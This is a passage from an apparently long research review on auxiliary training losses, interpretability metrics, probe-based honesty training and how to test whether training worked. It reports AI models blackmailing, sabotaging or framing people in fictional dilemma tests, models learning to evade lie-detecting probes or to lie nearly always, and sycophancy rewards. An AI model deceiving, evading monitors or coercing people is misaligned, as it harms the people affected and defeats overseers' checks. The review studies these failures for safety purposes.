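|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
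| Matching reward | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Correctness reward | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| Matching reward, then supervised answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

Each reward improved its own target but harmed the other's. Training on their sum left the model less accurate and less likely to admit the hint than the untrained model. A right answer added 3 points to the summed reward, while matching could add as many as 9, so a different weighting might have worked better.

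The last row shows the team's own method, which trains for the two goals separately. After reinforcement learning with the matching reward, it fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the correct answers, with a loss that excludes the reasoning. This kept most of both gains. But it also replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training for correctness, so the improvement may not come from the separation alone. One of the four test sets has only 120 questions, which makes differences of a point or two uncertain.

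The drop in task performance can also be small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for keeping to one language prevented this. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

Measures of legibility don't always agree with each other. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models the opening parts of reasoning from 12 open models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first, though its reasoning was among the longest and most repetitive. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning and ranked seventh. More accurate models tended to help weaker models less (rank correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, was 11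 points more accurate than Kimi-K2-Thinking but ranked 11th. The models differ in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that training for accuracy made their reasoning harder to follow.

### Sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability

Researchers often use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson et al., 2025) found a case where the two measures moved in opposite directions.

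The researchers trained models of about 3.6 million parameters on simple children's stories. During training, each model makes its predictions twice, once normally and once with learned gates that switch off all but the k most relevant units. The loss is the sum of the two cross-entropies. After training, they removed the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer.

The table shows the version in which each layer has its own gates. The circuits identify who receives something in a sentence, and the latents come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the finished model.

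| Model | Edges in the circuit | Active latents | Perplexity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 79 | 7.22 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| k = 8 | 36 | 5.00 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| k = 4 | 30 | 4.01 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| k = 2 | 54 | 4.90 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| k = 1 | 36 | 5.33 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

The gated models had smaller circuits and needed fewer latents, but their L1 norm was higher, which the team interprets as lower sparsity. The team tested a language model's descriptions of individual neurons in only one gated model, where they were somewhat more accurate, with an average score of 0.46 compared with 0.41.

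This result is less surprising than it sounds because the L1 norm can rise without more values becoming nonzero. The paper also describes it as a norm of activations in one place and of weights in another. The number of edges in a circuit and the number of active latents also measure sparsity, so one kind of sparsity increased while the L1 norm suggested a decrease.

The experiment is still a good reason not to use the L1 norm as a proxy for interpretability. *Sparse but Not Simpler* found the opposite mismatch, in which setting weights to zero did not reduce the number of components in a circuit, but OpenAI's weight-sparse models had much smaller circuits. Whether sparsity helps seems to depend on what is sparse and how it was made sparse, so developers who want interpretability should measure it separately.

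The gated models also lost capability. Perplexity rose by 13% to 15% in the models shown, and by up to 22% when one set of gates controlled the whole network. These increases, equivalent to 0.12 to 0.20 in cross-entropy, are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the method does not compromise language modelling.

### Larger models or more text

Different aspects of interpretability can also compete for compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only about half as much text. To study this choice, Madsen and colleagues fitted each of Steerling's four interpretability metrics on their smaller models with the formula

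metric = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value the metric approaches as both grow. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. The sign is positive if lower values of the metric are better.

At equal compute, larger models detected the labelled concepts better and had a lower independence loss, which is meant to indicate better separation between known and unknown concepts. Models trained on more text had concepts that more closely matched the words those concepts promote. The share of each prediction that passed through concepts depended on both model size and the amount of training text. No single split of compute between size and text was therefore best on all four metrics.

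Larger models' advantage on the independence loss may come partly from the loss formula, which divides by the square of the model's width and so favours wider models if the concept vectors keep the same length. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width at a fixed depth, and with the cube if depth grows in proportion, so this division alone would give an α between 0.67 and 1. The fitted values are 0.90 for diffusion models and 1.09 for next-token models, so the formula could explain most of the apparent advantage.

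The fits also describe the small models better than they predict large ones. For Steerling, the formula predicted an independence loss of 0.62, but the actual value after mid-training was 1.55. A simpler formula based only on total compute predicted 2.16, which was closer. The trade-off between model size and amount of training text is plausible for the range of models tested, but a developer should not use these fits to choose the size of a much larger model.

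### Agreeableness and calibration

Training also makes models agreeable, usually as a side effect of rewarding answers that people like. Sahoo tested whether a reward for agreeing with users makes a model's confidence less reliable. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original, one fine-tuned on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording.

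Sahoo then gave each version 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and took the probability of its chosen option as its confidence.

| Training | Calibration error | Largest gap in any confidence band | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Trivia with correct answers | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| Reward for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% |

The calibration error rose by only 0.006 compared with the original model, although the paper's title refers to a "calibration collapse". A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). The comparison with the trivia model gave a p-value of 0.41. The 95% interval for the original model's calibration error runs from 0.075 to 0.126.

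The experiment also does not show that agreeableness is harmless to calibration. Training lasted only 750 steps and worked against Qwen's existing behaviour, since the untrained model corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo checked. The test questions contained no user opinions, so they could not reveal overconfidence that appears only when a user states one. Because the reward favoured confident wording as well as agreement, even a clear rise in calibration error would not have shown which of the two caused it.

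Sahoo also adjusted each model's probabilities after training, using 200 questions to fit the correction and 800 to test it. The calibration error fell to 0.060 for the original model, 0.037 for the trivia model and 0.042 for the agreeable one. Sahoo takes the gap between the last two as a sign of lasting damage from the agreement reward. But the original model, which never received that reward, had the largest remaining error.

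### Sparsity and honesty

There is little evidence on whether sparsity affects truthfulness. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) studies pruning, which sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. Its proposed method gives priority to the layers most useful for lie detection. In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the method made it easier to detect false statements from the pruned models' activations and improved their scores on TruthfulQA.

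This suggests that the choice of weights to remove can affect a lie-detecting probe, so a developer who prunes a model should retest its probes. But pruning a finished model is different from training it with a sparsity term, which lets the model adapt. Also, TruthfulQA measures correctness, not honesty. A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, with and without a sparsity term, and compare their calibration errors and honesty scores on MASK.

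## Testing whether training produced the intended property

Developers need tests that a model could not have learned to pass without acquiring the intended property, because a low value of an auxiliary loss term does not prove that training produced that property. A good score on a benchmark such as MASK likewise does not prove that a model is honest.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. The law applies to auxiliary loss terms because gradient descent lowers a term through whatever changes increase the rest of the loss the least.

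Suppose a probe gives a model a dishonesty score of 1. Training can lower the score by x by making the model more honest, and by y by moving the activations to where the probe no longer detects the dishonesty. These changes raise the task loss by x² and y²/4, respectively. To bring the score to zero, x + y must equal 1, and the combination that raises the task loss least is x = 0.2 and y = 0.8. It raises the loss by 0.20, whereas honesty alone would raise it by 1. The score falls to zero, but only a fifth of the drop comes from the model becoming more honest.

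Giving the term a larger weight doesn't help, because it increases both changes in the same ratio. That ratio depends on the penalty for each change. If the penalty for hiding the dishonesty were 4y² instead, the best combination would be x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. The probe score would be zero in both cases, so a developer couldn't use it to tell which one occurred.

The same thing happened in several of the systems described earlier. A sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by absorbing one concept into another, and Steerling can lower its independence loss by shrinking a vector.

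### Why data alone cannot identify the intended factors

For some properties, even unlimited data can't show whether training found the right solution. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to one factor behind the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture. Researchers tried to learn such representations without labels by training variational autoencoders with extra loss terms that reward statistical independence between these numbers. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no such method can work in general without assumptions about both the model and the data.

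The simplest case has two independent factors, size s and brightness b, each with a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Their joint density is

p(s, b) = (1/2π) e^(−(s² + b²)/2)

This depends only on s² + b², the squared distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change distances, so it leaves the density as it was. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

u = (s + b)/√2

v = (b − s)/√2

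If size s and brightness b are independent and standard normal, then so are u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2. Any program that draws pictures from s and b can be rewritten to draw the same pictures equally often from u and v, since s = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2. But increasing the size by 1 without changing the brightness raises u by 0.71 and lowers v by 0.71, so a code made of u and v mixes the two factors that people care about.

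The pictures give no reason to prefer s and b to u and v, or to any other rotation of them. A loss that rewards accurate reconstruction and independent codes can be equally low for all these pairs. Training may still produce one pair because it is easier for the network to compute, but which pair is easier depends on the network's design, and that pair need not match what people mean by size and brightness.

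The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a density. Converting each factor to a Gaussian, rotating the Gaussians together and converting them back gives a new set of factors. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), points out that changing any original factor then changes every new one. A code that is disentangled for one set is therefore entangled for the other.

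Locatello and colleagues found in experiments that the methods enforced the properties their losses encouraged, but the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the choice of metric sometimes changed which representations counted as disentangled. More disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks, which was one reason for wanting it.

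### What labels and assumptions add

Labels remove the ambiguity for the factors they cover. If some pictures have labels for size, a developer can check how well a single number in the code predicts size. The disentangled code contains s itself, so the error is zero. The best prediction from u alone is u/√2, which has an average squared error of 0.5. A concept loss can therefore distinguish two codes that looked identical without labels.

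Assumptions about how the data arose can also help. Suppose both factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a large value of one coordinate restricts the other to a narrow range, so the rotated factors are no longer independent. If we know that the data are a linear mixture of factors like these, a penalty on dependence can recover the original factors, apart from their order, sign and scale. If the mixture could be nonlinear, the theorem applies again.

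Three-quarters of Steerling's concepts have no labels, and its pretraining losses depend on the unlabelled concepts only through their sum, û. A different set of concepts with the same sum would give the same losses, so a low loss is no evidence that any one unlabelled concept is meaningful. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that few concepts are present at a time, but this doesn't fully determine which features they find. Madsen and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained with different random seeds found different sets of features.

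### Steerling's concepts that did not respond

Even a labelled concept can match its label on ordinary text and fail when someone tries to use it. Late in Steerling's pretraining, three of the four interpretability metrics had changed only modestly, and the language-modelling loss was steady. Madsen and colleagues then tested whether they could steer the model, which means making it write about a concept by adding that concept's vector to its activations:

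h ← h + γe

Here e is the concept's vector Kᵢ scaled to length 1, and γ is the strength of the injection. The program makes this injection at every hidden token, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The team generated 128 tokens for each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. The team took the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

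| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering brought out the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting did, but it produced much worse text. About a third of the less frequent concepts did not activate at any strength.

The team's explanation is that Steerling's training included no injected vectors. The design of the concept module makes this plausible. One set of parameters detects a concept in h, and a separate vector, Kᵢ, represents it in the output. The concept loss trains the detector on ordinary text, and the rating of each concept's tokens depends on what Kᵢ does to the output. Neither depends on whether the detector responds when someone adds Kᵢ to h. For example, if h consisted of two numbers and the detector used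 only the first, it would not respond to an injection of (0, 1), however strong.

Steerling divides each token's score exactly into contributions from concepts, but that doesn't prevent this failure. The division predicts the effect of changing a concept's contribution just before the output layer. Steering changes activations in earlier layers, and the division doesn't describe how the rest of the network processes those changes.

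### The respond and express losses

In mid-training, the team added short phases of practice with injected vectors. These used about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens, because the original labels covered whole chunks and did not show where the model should respond. At each hidden token labelled with a concept, the program injected that concept's vector and added two losses:

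L_respond = −average of log k

L_express = −average of log P(T)

Here k is the injected concept's activation, and P(T) is the total probability the model assigns to T, a list of tokens typical of the concept. These are the tokens with the highest lift, which is a token's frequency in text about the concept divided by its frequency in all text. For example, a token that makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens in text about sailing but 1 in 20,000 overall has a lift of 20.

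An activation of 0.05 gives a respond loss of 3.0, while one of 0.9 gives 0.11. The express loss is needed because an active concept can still promote filler words. If the typical words have a total probability of 0.2, the express loss is 1.61. A model could lower this loss by repeating a single typical word, so the team kept the ordinary language-modelling loss on during these phases. They turned off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses. Both new losses had a weight of 1.

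To measure the effect, the team trained two models from the same checkpoint on 10 billion tokens, differing only in the steering phases. The last row averages five benchmarks.

| | Before mid-training | Without steering phases | With steering phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Quality | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Benchmark average | 43.8% | 52.0% | 51.9% |

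The model lost almost no capability overall in this short run. Its school mathematics score fell by 1.6 points, and its MMLU score rose by 1.4.

The model trained without steering phases showed about four-fifths of the rise in the concept rating, so the new losses added little to how strongly concepts appeared. Nearly all of the improvement in the quality of steered text appeared only with the steering phases. The new losses may have caused that improvement, but so may the language-modelling loss, which trained the model to predict real text while a vector was being injected. A run with injections but without the two new losses would separate these explanations.

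After the full mid-training run of 150 billion tokens, the ratings were 1.25 for concept and 1.06 for quality, with a harmonic mean of 1.15. That is lower than in the short run and about the same as with prompting before mid-training. The steering phases came near the beginning, so later training may have undone some of their benefit, although the two runs also used different mixtures of text.

These averages don't show how many of the less frequent concepts still fail to respond, and those failures were the most serious part of the original problem. The steering test is also weaker evidence than before because training now includes the same kind of injection. The ratings of the generated text are still a useful check because neither new loss uses them.

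### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tried to correct bad behaviour in its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the training examples instead of adding a loss term, but they too optimised a measurable stand-in for a broader property. Their main test put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the scenarios.

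| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons stated | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the examples differ greatly from the test. Models trained on the two best datasets did about equally well on the test, so a developer with only that test could not have told them apart. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

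Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train a model on scenarios like those in the test, because this can remove the misbehavior the test measures without fixing the wider problem. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. Its rate of blackmail was close to zero, but in situations far from those in training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

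Claude had rewritten the advice in the distant examples to fit the company's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so using distant examples was not enough by itself. The content of the answers mattered at least as much as the kind of situation.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and found that a small change of wording could reveal incomplete learning. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. This is an easy test for any property that a model is supposed to have in general, since switching between "Claude" and "you" shouldn't change the answer.

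Better training methods have not eliminated the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

There is also evidence that training aimed at benchmarks can have broad effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who each had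 up to eight hours.

Using several benchmarks may explain the difference from Anthropic's first attempt, since a narrow trick is less likely to do well on all of them. But these results are for the strongest methods, so they don't show that a typical method would generalise as well. A developer has to measure generalisation separately for each change to training.

### The dispute over training on internals

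Probes and other interpretability tools could provide a separate test because they examine activations instead of behaviour. Many safety researchers therefore oppose using them in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of the best-known critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts (x in the earlier example) and some that are harder to detect (y). In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" and advised developers to train only on a model's final output.

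Nanda's post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on using internals in training without recommending it for the most advanced models. Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy, so experiments should settle whether activations are a worse target than behaviour. Some properties, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched, may also be easier to specify through activations.

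Nanda's other main argument is that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. The probe has to be very robust if a model can do its task only by evading it, but if an honest method is nearly as easy, the probe only has to make evasion harder than that method. This fits the earlier example, where raising the penalty for hiding from y²/4 to 4y² increased the honest share of the improvement from a fifth to four-fifths.

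In Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement learning experiments with lie detectors, a good detector led to a mostly honest model, and a mediocre one led to a model that nearly always lied. This is consistent with Nanda's view that robustness is a matter of degree, but the mediocre detector also missed most of the model's lies, as the critics feared. In the experiments' dataset, an undetected lie earned more reward than the truth, so the effect could be weaker where lying brings no advantage.

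Nanda worries most about probes that developers repeatedly refit during training. If the probe is frozen, a model may move the relevant information to another direction, where a new probe can find it. Refitting penalises each new location, which might eventually push the information into a form that no simple probe can detect. Nanda accepts that refitting would probably also make the training more effective. One commenter objected that if a refitted probe can find the information after the first move, there is no reason to expect it to fail after the next. Nanda replied that continued refitting puts much more pressure on the model to make the property impossible to probe.

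So far, the honesty experiment supports the commenter's view, because probes refitted after training worked about as well as probes fitted before it. But that training run was very short, and Nanda is concerned about sustained pressure.

A commenter on Nanda's post also raised a practical objection, predicting that AI companies would adopt any useful technique of this kind unless someone had already shown that it made models harder to monitor. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily test for this. That is true for models with public weights, but outsiders can't fit probes to a model whose activations they can't access.

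The better these tools are, the more a developer would lose by spoiling them. In February 2026, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector and described the use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports as experimental. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though these were not reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As written reasoning becomes less informative, a test of activations that has been kept out of training becomes more valuable, which strengthens the critics' case.

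Byrnes agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models, but defends a different design. A person can believe that a friend is suffering without wanting it, and the belief can trigger distress even if the friend is far away. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the brain bases some rewards on the content of its own beliefs. These rewards change what the person wants, while a separate process updates the beliefs based on how well predictions turn out. The rewards therefore can't directly reshape the beliefs to avoid detection.

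Byrnes later added a correction. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, and the detector recognises only one of them. Rewards won't directly create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, they will make the system more likely to use it again. Partial successes could also lead towards such a plan step by step. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than ordinary training against a probe, but does not claim that it would work.

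Language models have no clear division between beliefs and desires, so nobody can apply this design to them directly. Prasad and colleagues' method of reducing false claims resembles one part of it, because the probes that supply its reward run on a frozen copy of the original model. The weakness Byrnes identified remains, since reinforcement learning can still reinforce false claims that the probes fail to detect. Prasad and colleagues' results show that the approach can reduce errors, but are not evidence about deliberate deception.

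None of this evidence justifies a ban on research, and small experiments are the only way to find out how much damage each method does. But the critics are right that developers can't use the same detector to train a model and to check that the training worked. They need another test that is different enough to fail independently of the detector.

### What each test can and cannot show

| Test | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
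|---|---|---|
| A metric left out of the loss | The improvement is not limited to the term's own formula | Anything that neither the metric nor the term measures |
| A new distribution of inputs | The property extends beyond the training cases | Failures in situations unlike either set |
| An intervention on the claimed mechanism | Changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour | Other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour |
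| A freshly fitted probe | The information is still present in a readable form | Whether the model uses that information |
| An independent audit | People looking for failures did not find them | Rare failures and ones nobody thought to look for |

A metric left out of the loss is usually the easiest test to run, but developers can still optimise it by accident. In pretraining, no term in Steerling's loss directly rewarded concepts for promoting tokens that match their names. But the team chose its teacher-forcing schedule partly because that schedule raised the rating of those tokens, and the express loss rewarded much the same thing in mid-training. The final rating was therefore not a fully independent check.

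New inputs are most useful when the intended property and a likely shortcut would produce different results. Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender separated the two for the pronoun circuits, while many more sentences of the original kind would have added almost nothing. An equivalent test for honesty would use cases where telling the truth and pleasing the grader require different answers.

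Interventions are the best evidence that a part of a model does what its label suggests. They revealed Steerling's silent concepts when the passive metrics had not. But an intervention can have side effects that look like evidence about the mechanism. When the Steerling team tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution from every token's score, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The concept's contribution to those words' scores had been negative, so subtracting it raised them. The team corrected this by subtracting only positive contributions.

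A newly trained probe needs a control, such as the same probe fitted to a model with random weights, to show how much of the accuracy remains. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information accurately even from randomised representations, and others in which probes detected features that the model did not use. If a probe fails, the information may be gone or may be in a form that this kind of probe can't detect. Trying several kinds of probe helps distinguish these cases but can't rule out that the information is still there.

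Audits cover more situations, but a clean result doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. The calculation also applies only to situations like the ones tested. Kutasov and colleagues likewise caution that Opus 4.5's 0% rate on the dilemmas does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Their automated audit was separate from the training data, but Anthropic designed both, so an outside auditor might look for different failures.

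The right combination of tests depends on the claim. To show that certain concepts control a model's output, researchers should intervene on those concepts, including rare ones. To show that a model is honest, they need to put it under new kinds of pressure to lie, check what it believes, and have it audited by people who did not choose the training examples. Every test becomes less informative when developers use its results to decide what to train next, so they should save at least one until they have finished making changes.
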